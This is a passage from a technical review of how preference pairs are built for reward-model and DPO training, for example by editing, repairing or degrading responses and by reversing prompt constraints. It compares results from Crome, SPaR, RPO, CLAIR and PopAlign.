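The cleanest comparison found no benefit from showing the generator the chosen response, and the two that found a benefit also gave the generator a different task. RMBoost lost its lead when its instructions no longer said what to make worse. These results suggest that telling the generator specifically what fault to introduce matters more than showing it the chosen response. They don't rule out a benefit from doing both. Testing that would require using the same fault instructions with and without the chosen response in the prompt, keeping the chosen responses the same, and training on equal numbers of pairs.

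### Edited responses in newer reward models

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also supports edits with a specific target. Its method, Crome, adds edited pairs to UltraFeedback. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality, and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. The goal is to change as little else as possible, so these pairs are closer to near misses than RMBoost's are.

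Crome also takes pairs of answers and puts them under an unrelated question, where neither is any use. These pairs are labeled as ties, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest when $\Delta$ is zero, so the reward model learns not to prefer a longer or neater answer when neither addresses the question.

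Srivastava and colleagues compare Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons involving answers to other prompts. The results below are for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B-IT that score each response separately. The last column shows accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs held out from training.

| Method | RewardBench average | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | UltraFeedback |
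|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 79.14% | 58.85% | 69.30% | 91.17% | 74.60% |
| RRM | 83.46% | 69.15% | 73.13% | 94.35% | 74.75% |
| Crome | 85.46% | 65.83% | 84.05% | 95.70% | 74.00% |

Crome had the highest average, mostly because of its safety scores. On the harder chat section, it beat RRM in three of six combinations of base model and training setup and lost in the other three. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback was half a point lower, which is consistent with edited pairs shifting the training distribution, but the difference is too small to rely on.

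The edits don't account for all of the improvement. Without the tie pairs, Crome was less accurate than any version that included them. The experiment also has no version with the same number of pairs that Gemini wrote from scratch, so it can't show that editing is better than writing a bad answer independently.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, make a more direct comparison, but for image captions. They train a small scoring layer on the internal representations of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, without changing the model itself. The chosen response is a caption from the web, and the rejected one is usually the same caption with one detail altered, such as a blue fence instead of a red one.

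Their analysis shows why the choice of rejected response matters so much. If the scoring model could take any form, its best score for caption $y$ of image $x$ would be

$$s^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y\mid x)} + C$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale and $C$ is a constant. Anything more common in chosen captions than in rejected ones raises the score, whether or not it has to do with quality. If a phrase appears in 20% of chosen captions and 5% of rejected ones, its presence alone makes the ratio four times as large. The result applies to comparisons between captions from different pairs, which make up seven-eighths of the loss in this setup.

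A scoring layer trained with captions of other images as the rejected responses reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench, a test of vision-language reward models, than the model had before training. It had mainly learned to detect whether a caption was about the right subject, along with cues from length and style. In another test, where people wrote the chosen captions and a model wrote the rejected ones, the resulting scores picked the better response on the same benchmark only 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Authorship revealed which caption was the chosen one, as it can in datasets whose chosen and rejected responses come from two different models.

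Altered captions also beat the same number of preference pairs from an existing dataset, RLAIF-V, by 3 to 4 points, but the researchers trained only the scoring layer in that comparison. When they trained the whole model on the RLAIF-V pairs, its accuracy rose by 11 points to 61.3%, about the same as when they trained only the scoring layer on altered captions. Edited pairs may therefore have a greater advantage when only a small part of the model is trained.

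A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee a more useful reward model, either. Li and colleagues retrained the scoring layer on captions and answers that Qwen3-VL had written and automatic checks had sorted into right and wrong. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, another such benchmark, was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% for the version trained on altered captions. But when they used the retrained layer to choose the best of 16 captions, the share that mentioned an object missing from the image was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the model's ordinary captions. Selecting with the layers trained on altered captions gave no such improvement.

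The same automatic check for missing objects supplied both the caption labels and the final measure, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. The gain is still a reason to test reward models on mistakes made by the model they will be used with. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) offers a partial alternative for systems that use tools, a benchmark that combines real mistakes from several models with rule-based changes and small edits to high-scoring attempts. Scoring these sources separately would show whether a reward model trained on edited responses also recognizes real mistakes.

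## Which kind makes a model follow instructions better?

Training on pairs of closely related responses has generally improved instruction-following more than training on independent samples. In these experiments, however, a model usually writes a faulty response and then repairs it. None of them degrade a good response, so the results are better evidence about repairing responses than about degrading them.

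### Two stories and one closing sentence

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues against building preference pairs from independent samples, because the responses can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the instruction. In its example, a user asks for a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details". The model might retell *Little Red Riding Hood* with the right ending in one response and *Hansel and Gretel* with the wrong ending in another. Training on this pair makes the first tale more likely and the second less likely, although the choice of tale is irrelevant to the instruction.

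The useful part of such a pair can be very small. If each story has about 300 tokens and the closing sentence has six, that sentence supplies only about 1% of the log-probability terms in the DPO loss. If the rejected response is instead the same story without that sentence, the terms for the shared text cancel, and the gradient comes only from the closing sentence and the markers that end each response.

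Cheng and colleagues tested the argument on two artificial tasks. One asked for a certain number of a given letter, such as twelve copies of "a", in upper or lower case. The rejected response was always in lower case and had the wrong number of letters. One dataset paired it with a correct lower-case response and the other with a correct upper-case one. The model trained on the upper-case responses quickly learned to write capitals, but learned to produce the right number of letters less well than the other model.

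The other task asked for a story with a given opening sentence and a given closing sentence, and the rejected response left one of them out. Training worked well when the chosen response told the same story as the rejected one but included both sentences. When the chosen response told a different story, training made the model less accurate.

The letter task exaggerates the problem, because the chosen response was in capitals in every pair. Samples from a single model rarely differ so consistently in an irrelevant feature, although responses from two different models may. The story task is closer to ordinary sampling, so its result is more worrying for anyone who builds pairs by sampling.

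### Repairing a failed response

SPaR creates related pairs by revision. It uses two copies of a model, an actor that answers prompts and a refiner that judges and repairs the answers. For models of up to 9 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned both copies on examples from GPT-4o mini. They then ran three rounds of training, each with 10,000 prompts that contained several constraints. A round works like this:

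1. The actor answers each prompt several times.
2. The refiner judges every response five times, and the majority verdict decides whether it meets all the constraints. A response that fails becomes a rejected response.
3. The refiner writes several repaired versions of the failed response and judges each one.
4. If none passes, the refiner repairs the repaired versions. The search continues until a version passes or the budget of 15 runs out.
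5. The version that passes becomes the chosen response.
6. The actor trains on about 5,000 of these pairs with DPO, plus a small fine-tuning loss on the chosen responses. The refiner trains on its successful repairs and on judgments that matched the majority.

This search explores the repairs level by level. Cheng and colleagues also tried a search that follows one line of repairs to its end before starting another. On 200 failed responses, GPT-4o accepted 79.0% of the final repairs from each search, 71.0% when the refiner kept revising a single version with the same budget, and 69.5% when the refiner had only one attempt.

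The refiner accepted 90.5% of its own repairs from the level-by-level search, a higher share than GPT-4o did, so at least an eighth of the repairs it approved must have failed GPT-4o's check. A repair that failed can still be better than the original, so the label isn't necessarily wrong, but the chosen response may break one of the constraints that the pair is meant to train the model to follow.

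### How much did the repaired pairs help?

Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of IFEval prompts and individual instructions that the model satisfied under strict scoring. It also shows the model's average score on FollowBench, a benchmark of 820 prompts that includes constraints on style and content.

| Version | IFEval prompts | IFEval instructions | FollowBench |
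|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning, before DPO | 73.4 | 80.6 | 66.8 |
| Full method | 78.0 | 83.7 | 68.8 |
| One round of training only | 77.1 | 83.5 | 66.8 |
| No tree search | 76.0 | 82.9 | 67.1 |
| No refinement | 75.4 | 82.1 | 65.7 |

Removing refinement hurt performance the most. On FollowBench, the model ended up slightly worse than before DPO. But the drop on IFEval was 14 of 541 prompts, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain which pairs replaced the repaired ones. The replacements were presumably independent samples that the refiner had sorted into passes and failures. If so, the two training sets would differ in more than how similar the paired responses are. A pair of independent samples needs at least one response that passes, so prompts on which the actor always fails would be excluded. Repair is most useful for those prompts.

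Cheng and colleagues report an average string similarity of 0.90 for repaired pairs and 0.85 for independently sampled ones. That is a small difference for an argument that depends on removing irrelevant variation, though string similarity is a crude measure because it doesn't account for whether the words that differ are related to the constraint.

Their comparison with other training methods is broader. Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding build pairs from independently sampled responses, which the model grades itself. SELF trains the model on responses it has improved using written feedback, and uses no rejected responses. Each IFEval score below is the average of the strict and loose results, by prompt and by instruction.

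| Method | LLaMA3-8B, IFEval | LLaMA3-8B, FollowBench | Mistral-7B, IFEval | Mistral-7B, FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 79.3 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Meta-Rewarding | 79.9 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 64.1 |
| SELF | 80.4 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 62.3 |
| SPaR, three rounds | 81.8 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 64.7 |

SPaR had the best score in every column. On IFEval, SELF also beat both methods that used independent pairs, and with Mistral-7B its lead over them was more than half as large as SPaR's. Much of SPaR's advantage there may therefore come from having better responses to imitate, regardless of which responses the model learns to reject. The FollowBench results are evidence against this explanation, since SELF had the lowest score with both models. The methods also started from different fine-tuning data, so the table doesn't show how much the contrast within each pair contributed.

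### Changing the instruction instead

A dataset builder can also keep the same responses and change the prompt. This suits a common weakness in models, which is that they can fail when an instruction changes slightly. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that a change as small as "at most 600 words" to "at most 610 words" could turn many successes into failures.

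One test adds nine close variants of each IFEval prompt and counts a success only if a model satisfies all ten versions. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this test. Qwen3-0.6B, the least reliable, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Fine-tuning on prompts similar to the test prompts improved instruction-following even without rejected responses. Dong and colleagues made further variants of the IFEval prompts, collected correct answers from LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The model's score on the stricter measure rose steadily and passed 45% after 200 training steps. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, slightly lowered the score. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test, because the new prompts and the test prompts both came from IFEval and the researchers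 removed only exact duplicates. The result is still a useful baseline for preference training, which requires a rejected response as well as a good one for every prompt.

*Suri* (2024) goes furthest in changing the prompt, because each training example has only one response. The method is for long texts, which are difficult to compare because so many aspects matter. It pairs a response $y$ with a correct instruction $x_w$ and a corrupted one $x_l$, and adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning:

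$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_w)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x_l)}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuning loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added term, and the odds of a response are its probability divided by one minus its probability. If the odds are equal under both instructions, the log of their ratio is zero and $-\log\sigma$ is about 0.69. If the odds are four times as high under the correct instruction, $-\log\sigma$ falls to about 0.22.

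For the basil prompt, the corrupted instruction might ask for at least five commas instead of none. The model would have to make the same three bullet points more likely under the original prompt than under the corrupted one. It can't use the response's length or style to tell the two prompts apart, because the response is the same for both. It could still tell them apart if the corrupted instruction reads oddly or contradicts itself, but that clue would be in the prompt.

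The same swap wouldn't carry over directly to DPO, because the $Z(x)$ terms cancel only when both responses answer the same prompt. *Suri* uses a loss adapted from ORPO, which compares odds directly and has no $Z(x)$ term.

### Reversing the constraints a response breaks

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, change the prompt but keep two independent responses. They want to remove the noise that arises when each response meets a constraint that the other breaks, which is different from the noise Cheng and colleagues describe.

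Suppose a prompt asks for exactly three bullet points and no commas. Response A has three bullet points and a comma, while response B has four bullet points and no commas. Each meets one constraint, so a method that ranks responses by how many constraints they meet would discard the pair. If the prompt had several more constraints, A might meet more of them than B, and training would then favor a response with a comma over one without.

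Huang and colleagues reverse whichever constraints the chosen response breaks. Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points and no commas. Response A has three bullet points but uses commas, while response B has no commas but the wrong number of bullet points. If the prompt instead asks for three bullet points and at least one comma, A satisfies both constraints and B satisfies neither. If it asks for a number of bullet points other than three and no commas, B satisfies both and A satisfies neither. Two responses that seemed equally good therefore produce two training pairs with clear labels.

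Perfect responses, which meet every constraint in the prompt, are hard to get when there are many constraints. A model that meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all of them in 51% of its responses when there are three, but in only 26% when there are six. Huang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. They could build a pair with a perfect chosen response for 59% of the prompts with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of those with five or more. Having GPT-4o mini refine the best response raised these figures to 81% and 28%.

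They also change the DPO loss so that pairs that differ on more constraints need a larger margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l) - \gamma g\big)$$

Here $g$ is the number of constraints that one response meets and the other breaks, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Both log-ratios use the altered prompt, so $Z(x)$ still cancels.

The table compares this method, called RPO, with DPO on pairs ranked by the number of constraints met. SysBench tests whether a model keeps following a developer's standing instructions over five turns of conversation. The Multi-IF scores are averages over all three turns and cover only English and Chinese.

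| Model | Multi-IF, untrained | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, RPO | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.56 | 66.66 | 69.18 | 62.53 | 67.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.57 | 75.92 | 78.15 | 70.64 | 77.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.20 | 63.11 | 66.27 | 59.49 | 63.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.15 | 76.10 | 78.35 | 75.84 | 76.97 |

Ordinary DPO on independent pairs changed Multi-IF scores by less than one point in every case, while RPO raised them by about 2.6 to 3.2 points. DPO improved SysBench scores by 6 to 10 points, but the training conversations had the same format as SysBench. The gains from independent pairs seem to have transferred poorly to other kinds of constraint.

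More data didn't close the gap between RPO and DPO. With 5,000 pairs each, Llama-3.1-8B met 83.5% of the SysBench constraints after RPO and 80.6% after DPO. With 20,000 pairs each, it met 83.1% and 80.3%.

These results complicate the case for near-copies. The two responses in an RPO pair can tell different stories or give different advice, as in ordinary sampling, but instruction-following still improved once the labels agreed with the constraints. Irrelevant differences in content therefore can't be the only problem with independent pairs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the clearer labels, because the loss function changed too.

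Huang and colleagues also found a drawback to small differences. They trained models on sets of 5,000 pairs and varied how many constraints the two responses in a pair differed on. Training on pairs that differed on at least three constraints gave a score of 61.3% on the third turn of Multi-IF, compared with 59.4% for pairs that differed on only one. They suggest that a single mistake by the judge can reverse the label of a pair that differs on one constraint, but rarely does so when the pair differs on several. A dataset builder who checks constraints with a program might avoid this problem.

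Some constraints have no sensible opposite, so reversing them can produce unrealistic requests. A user may well ask for fewer than 200 words, but would hardly ever ask for any number of bullet points except three.

### Failures that suit another prompt

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* tries to avoid such artificial requests. Its method starts with boundary failures, which are responses that break the original instruction but would be good answers to a similar one. The researchers repair each failure and pair the repaired response, as chosen, with the failed one, as rejected, as in SPaR. For some failures, they also write a new prompt that the failed response satisfies and add a second pair in which that response is chosen.

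Their main experiment trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher:

1. The student answers 2,000 prompts three times each, which gives 6,000 responses. In 3,420 of them, it meets some of the constraints but not all.
2. The researchers focus on the 2,428 failures that meet at least half the constraints.
3. The teacher explains what is wrong with a failed response but doesn't rewrite it. The student receives the prompt, its failed response and the teacher's hint, and tries again.
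4. If the new response meets every constraint, it becomes the chosen response and the failure becomes the rejected one. This produces 1,443 forward pairs.
5. The teacher looks for failures that are coherent, complete and truthful, and whose only real problem is a mismatch with the instruction. It writes a new prompt for each one.
6. A teacher model checks that the failure fully satisfies the new prompt and that the repaired response is clearly worse there. Of 316 candidates, 282 pass and become reverse pairs.

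In the new prompt, the teacher has to replace the constraint that the student broke with one that describes what the student wrote. If the student had added a comma to the basil answer, only deleting the comma rule would make both responses acceptable and leave no reason to prefer either.

In one example, the prompt asks which country has the world's largest clock and requires an answer in Ukrainian with a particular opening word and a postscript. The student names the world's largest country instead. The new prompt asks for the largest country and specifies the formatting the student used, so the student's answer is correct for it. Most of the reverse pairs involve smaller changes. More than half involve format or structure, and only eight of the 282 involve a different question.

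The model trains on both kinds of pair with standard DPO. It learns from the forward pairs to reject a response under one prompt, and from the reverse pairs to prefer the same response under another. In a blind check of 200 held-out reverse pairs, human annotators preferred the originally rejected response under the new prompt 99% of the time.

### What the reverse pairs added

The researchers compared the full method with training on forward pairs alone and with two other versions. One attached the new prompts to the wrong pairs of responses. The other reversed the broken constraints mechanically, much as Huang and colleagues do. All the trained models had the same number of steps. The Multi-IF scores are averages across eight languages.

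| Benchmark | Untrained | Forward pairs only | With mismatched prompts | With mechanical reversal | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.18 | 87.36 | 88.28 | 88.62 | 90.27 |
| IFBench | 33.63 | 34.39 | 33.16 | 32.61 | 35.46 |
| Multi-IF, turn 1 | 85.72 | 87.21 | 87.57 | 86.89 | 87.93 |
| Multi-IF, turn 2 | 78.07 | 75.78 | 77.44 | 77.94 | 79.15 |
| Multi-IF, turn 3 | 69.45 | 66.14 | 68.32 | 69.26 | 70.48 |

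Training on the forward pairs alone barely changed the IFEval score and lowered the third-turn Multi-IF score by 3.3 points. These are the kind of pairs that Cheng and colleagues recommend, since the student made each chosen response by repairing the rejected one. A preference pair evidently needs more than two related responses to be useful.

Forward-only training also lengthened the average IFBench response from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 under the full method. Some answers may have reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. By step 100, the forward-only model was less likely to produce the chosen responses than it was before training. The full method avoided this problem, which is called likelihood displacement. SPaR's extra fine-tuning loss works against displacement, which may be one reason its repaired pairs did better.

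The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to avoid certain kinds of response regardless of the prompt. They tested this on 146 held-out reverse pairs, measuring whether training had shifted the model toward the failed response under the new prompt, where that response is the better one. Forward-only training did so in only 6.8% of the pairs, and adding the 282 reverse pairs raised this to 62.3%. Adding 282 duplicate forward pairs made no difference, while mechanical reversal produced the correct shift in 32.9% of the pairs.

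Both trained models still favored the repaired response under the original prompt in at least 99% of the pairs. The reverse pairs therefore worked as intended, but the test measures changes in probability rather than what a model would write.

The IFEval result is less certain. Across three repeat runs with different random seeds, the full method averaged 88.83 and forward-only training 87.79, a difference of about one point. The main comparison gives a difference of 2.9 points because its score for the full method is higher than in any repeat run, and its score for forward-only training is lower than in any of them. The worst repeat run of the full method scored 88.05, slightly below the best forward-only run at 88.09. With three runs each, chance could explain the difference.

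The Multi-IF gap is larger, at 4.3 points on the third turn, and the full method scored higher in 23 of the 24 combinations of language and turn. But the researchers didn't repeat that test with other seeds. On IFBench, the outcome depends on when training stops, since forward-only training averaged 36.22 after 60 steps, which is higher than the full method's score after 100.

Most of this evidence comes from a single 4B model. Two other models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were trained on pairs built from IFEval prompts. Under strict scoring, they satisfied about 7 and 4 more of IFBench's 300 prompts, respectively, with the full method than with forward-only training. These results follow the same pattern, but the differences are small and all three models come from the Qwen family.

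### No direct test of degradation

None of these experiments isolates the effect of letting the generator of the rejected response see the chosen one. In SPaR and in the forward pairs of *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, the model writes the rejected response before the chosen one exists. In the reverse pairs, the rejected response is a repair that the student wrote while seeing the chosen one, but the researchers don't compare these repairs with rejected responses written from the prompt alone. Huang and colleagues sample both responses independently, and *Suri* uses the same response twice. Wang and colleagues let the generator see the chosen response when they trained judges on answers to altered prompts, but they measured the judge's accuracy, not whether a model followed instructions.

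Part of the case for repaired pairs should also apply to degraded ones. Text that the two responses share cancels in the DPO loss, whether a model made the pair by adding a missing sentence to a story or by deleting one. But a repaired pair also contains a mistake that the model being trained made on its own, and a degraded pair may not. If repaired pairs work because they contain real mistakes, degrading good responses won't produce the same benefit.

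To separate these effects, researchers could build three datasets with the same repaired responses as the chosen responses. The rejected response would be the model's original failure in the first dataset and a different failed sample in the second. In the third, it would be a copy of the repaired response that a model had edited to break the same constraint as the original failure. A program could confirm that every rejected response breaks the constraint, so a lenient judge wouldn't affect the labels.

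Such a test would need several training runs per dataset. At a score of 80% on IFEval's 541 prompts, the standard error from the choice of prompts alone is about 1.7 points, larger than the one-point gain from the reverse pairs across three seeds.

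## What happens to dialogue and question answering?

The experiments on chat and question answering don't support the hypothesis that rejected responses written from scratch help a model follow instructions closely, but that their low quality harms its conversation and factual answers. Deliberately bad responses improved some chat scores, and in a recent study of factual questions, the rejected responses did harm because most of them were correct.

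### Bad text and bad answers

DPO steers the model away from the rejected response, so the quality of that response is not a measure of the quality of what the trained model writes.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the chosen response is "Canberra". If the rejected response is "Sydney", making it less likely should help, because it is wrong. Suppose instead that the rejected response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city between Sydney and Melbourne". This is a good answer, perhaps better than the chosen one, and making it less likely could make the model curter and less likely to name the right city.

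Poor text in rejected responses can still do harm indirectly, either through the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe or by teaching the model to avoid a harmless trait that most of the rejected responses share.

A direct test would change only how the rejected responses are made, measure their quality, and measure the trained model's conversation, factual accuracy and instruction-following. None of the studies below does all of this. RMBoost's question-answering results don't help because they measure the accuracy of reward models. Some evidence suggests that conditioned pairs can harm conversation. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, training only on repaired responses lowered later-turn scores.

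### Revising a weak answer into the chosen one

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the chosen response by revising the rejected one, a method they call contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to train, answered each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, then made the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging. It was told to copy every part that needed no correction.

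In one example, a user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama counts two Paris restaurants in one line and three in another. The revision corrects the first count but also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so training on the pair teaches a model more than counting.

The team compared CLAIR with three other datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. After filtering, each dataset had 29,000 to 32,000 pairs. The table shows how similar the paired responses were. Token overlap is the share of tokens in a pair that occur in both responses, and edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.

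| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Token overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of Llama's answer | Llama's answer | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| Two Llama samples | The one GPT-4 Turbo preferred | The other one | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| UltraFeedback pairs | The better of two answers from other models | The worse one | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| GPT-4 over Llama | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24.4% | 1,607 |

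CLAIR's pairs are the most similar by both measures, though only slightly more similar than two samples from Llama. The responses in each pair still differ far too much to be near misses. The average CLAIR revision took more than a thousand character changes, while adding a comma to the basil answer took fewer than ten.

### The advantage depended on the loss

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, taken from existing tests of trivia, exam knowledge, reading and reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo checks each model's answer against the known one. MixEval-Hard therefore measures question answering, although its ranking of models closely matches human votes on chatbots.

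Llama scored 41.45% before preference training. Each training run made 18 passes through the data, and the table shows the change in percentage points at the best of the 18 checkpoints. KTO-pair is a loss that compares each response's log-ratio with the model's average drift from the reference model.

| Loss | CLAIR | Two Llama samples | UltraFeedback pairs | GPT-4 over Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
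| DPO | +0.55 | +4.00 | +1.10 | −5.00 |
| KTO-pair | +2.15 | +2.45 | −1.00 | −1.20 |
| APO-zero | +7.65 | +4.65 | +0.80 | −1.70 |
| APO-down | −1.05 | +3.65 | +2.70 | −6.50 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | +0.65 | +0.65 | −1.95 | +2.45 |

With DPO, revised pairs did worse than two independent samples from Llama. They came out ahead only with APO-zero, one of two versions of anchored preference optimization (APO) that the team designed alongside CLAIR:

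$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\rho_w) + \sigma(\beta\rho_l) \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(\beta\rho_w) - \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\big)$$

APO-zero rewards the model for raising the chosen response's probability and, separately, for lowering the rejected one's. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's further. It is meant for datasets whose chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes. UltraFeedback is probably such a dataset for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because models ranked below it wrote about 80% of the chosen responses. APO-down worked best with that model and dataset.

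At the first training step, APO-zero pushes in the same direction as DPO because both log-ratios are zero. The two losses diverge later. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response's log-ratio is still 0 and the rejected one's has dropped to −30. DPO still weights both responses equally. APO-zero weights each response by the slope of $\sigma$, which is 0.25 for the chosen response and about 0.045 for the rejected one, so it pushes the chosen response up more than five times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down.

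In DPO, the text that both responses start with cancels out, but with the changed loss it gets a net increase in probability. This may be one reason CLAIR, whose pairs share the most text, gained so much from the change.

The 7.65-point gain probably overstates the benefit. It comes from the checkpoint that scored highest on the test itself, and this way of choosing favors runs whose scores fluctuate. With 988 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, CLAIR's best gain was 5.95 points, compared with 5.35 for two Llama samples. With DPO, the gains were 5.05 and 5.20 points, respectively.

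### Better answers to imitate, worse pairs to learn from

The most informative comparison is between CLAIR and the dataset that pairs GPT-4 Turbo's own answers with Llama's. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both and Llama wrote the rejected ones, but GPT-4 Turbo was given Llama's answer only in CLAIR.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote independently raised Llama's score by 2.45 points, compared with 0.65 for fine-tuning on the revisions. The 0.65 may be a copying error, because the entry for two Llama samples has the same gain, average and standard deviation. But the independent answers also produced a larger gain on the later version of the test, 5.05 points compared with 2.70.

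Once the loss contrasted the chosen responses with Llama's answers, the order reversed. DPO lowered the score by 5.00 points with independent answers and raised it by 0.55 with revisions, and the gap was wider with APO-zero. The rejected responses came from the same model in both datasets, so their quality can't explain the gap. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute it to irrelevant differences between independent answers, which the model learns along with the relevant ones when trained with a contrastive loss. This fits what Curci and colleagues found when one model always wrote the chosen response and another always wrote the rejected one.

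Like the results for SPaR's repaired pairs, this supports making the two responses related, but not degradation in particular.

### Trivia improved while exam scores fell

Scores on the three largest parts of MixEval-Hard don't fit the trade-off, which would lead us to expect independent pairs to harm factual answers and related pairs to protect them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best loss for each dataset.

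| Questions | Before training | CLAIR | Two Llama samples | UltraFeedback pairs | GPT-4 over Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (267) | 34.3 | 49.2 | 42.4 | 43.7 | 39.8 |
| MMLU, exam questions (231) | 43.7 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 36.8 | 34.6 |
| DROP, questions about a passage (167) | 50.2 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 58.9 |

All four datasets improved the trivia and reading scores and lowered the exam score. CLAIR had the largest gain on trivia, but the dataset that paired two Llama samples had the smallest loss on exam questions. UltraFeedback's pairs, which were the least alike by token overlap and mostly came from weaker models, raised the trivia score by 9.4 points.

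These pairs cover general requests, so the model probably did not learn many new facts from them. It may have started to give definite answers more often, or to phrase its answers in a way that GPT-3.5 Turbo could match more easily.

Independent samples did better in open-ended chat. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, two Llama samples raised the win rate by up to 7.63 points, while CLAIR raised it by at most 5.08. With DPO, the gains were 4.98 points for the Llama samples and 2.65 for CLAIR. The test covered only the two checkpoints from each run that had scored best on MixEval-Hard, so other checkpoints might have done better at chat.

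### Six ways to create a contrast

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately bad responses alongside other kinds in *PopAlign*. They combined six ways of making preference pairs, none of which needs a judge, and used all six on every UltraFeedback prompt. Yi-34B-Chat, an open model, wrote all the chosen responses, and they trained the much smaller Yi-6B-Chat.

To check how often the intended labels were right, the team had GPT-4 and PairRM, a reward model that compares responses, pick the better response in each pair. The last two columns show how often each model's choice matched the label in a sample of 200 pairs.

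| Method | How the two responses differ | GPT-4 | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Opposite descriptions, such as "helpful" and "unhelpful", before the response | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| Demonstrations | Good or bad example answers in the prompt | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| Planning | The model first works out how to write a good or a bad answer | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| Model size | Yi-34B-Chat's answer over Yi-6B-Chat's | 88.0% | 73.0% |
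| Leaderboard rank | Yi-34B-Chat's answer over that of Vicuna-33B, a lower-ranked model | 84.0% | 65.5% |
| Refinement | A model's second attempt over its first | 55.5% | 50.5% |

The prefix method comes from Yang and colleagues' RLCD. Planning improves on it by having the model identify what would make an answer to each prompt good or bad. For the basil question, a plan for a bad answer might be to recommend a sunny windowsill and ignore the limit on bullet points.

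Refinement is the only conditioned method of the six, and its labels were barely better than guessing. A model asked to improve an answer that was already good tended to add unnecessary detail. GPT-4 Turbo also received only general goals when it revised Llama's answers for CLAIR, but those answers came from a weaker model.

When the team trained on one kind of pair at a time, pairs made by planning improved helpfulness most, and those based on leaderboard rank improved harmlessness most. Pairs based on model size improved helpfulness more than harmlessness, and refinement pairs did the opposite. Planning also most reliably made the rejected response worse than the chosen one, so its effect on helpfulness is hard to reconcile with the idea that low-quality rejected responses harm conversation. However, agreement with the label measures the difference between the responses, not how bad the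 rejected one is. Planning may also improve the chosen response as much as it worsens the rejected one.

Combining all six methods gave the highest scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline model's on difficult user requests. The next table compares the combination with training on other pairs, and its AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

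| Training pairs for Yi-6B-Chat | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 11.8% | 4.1% |
| UltraFeedback's own pairs | 6.5 | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Two samples and a judge | 6.5 | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Prefix method alone | 6.1 | 16.9% | 3.9% |
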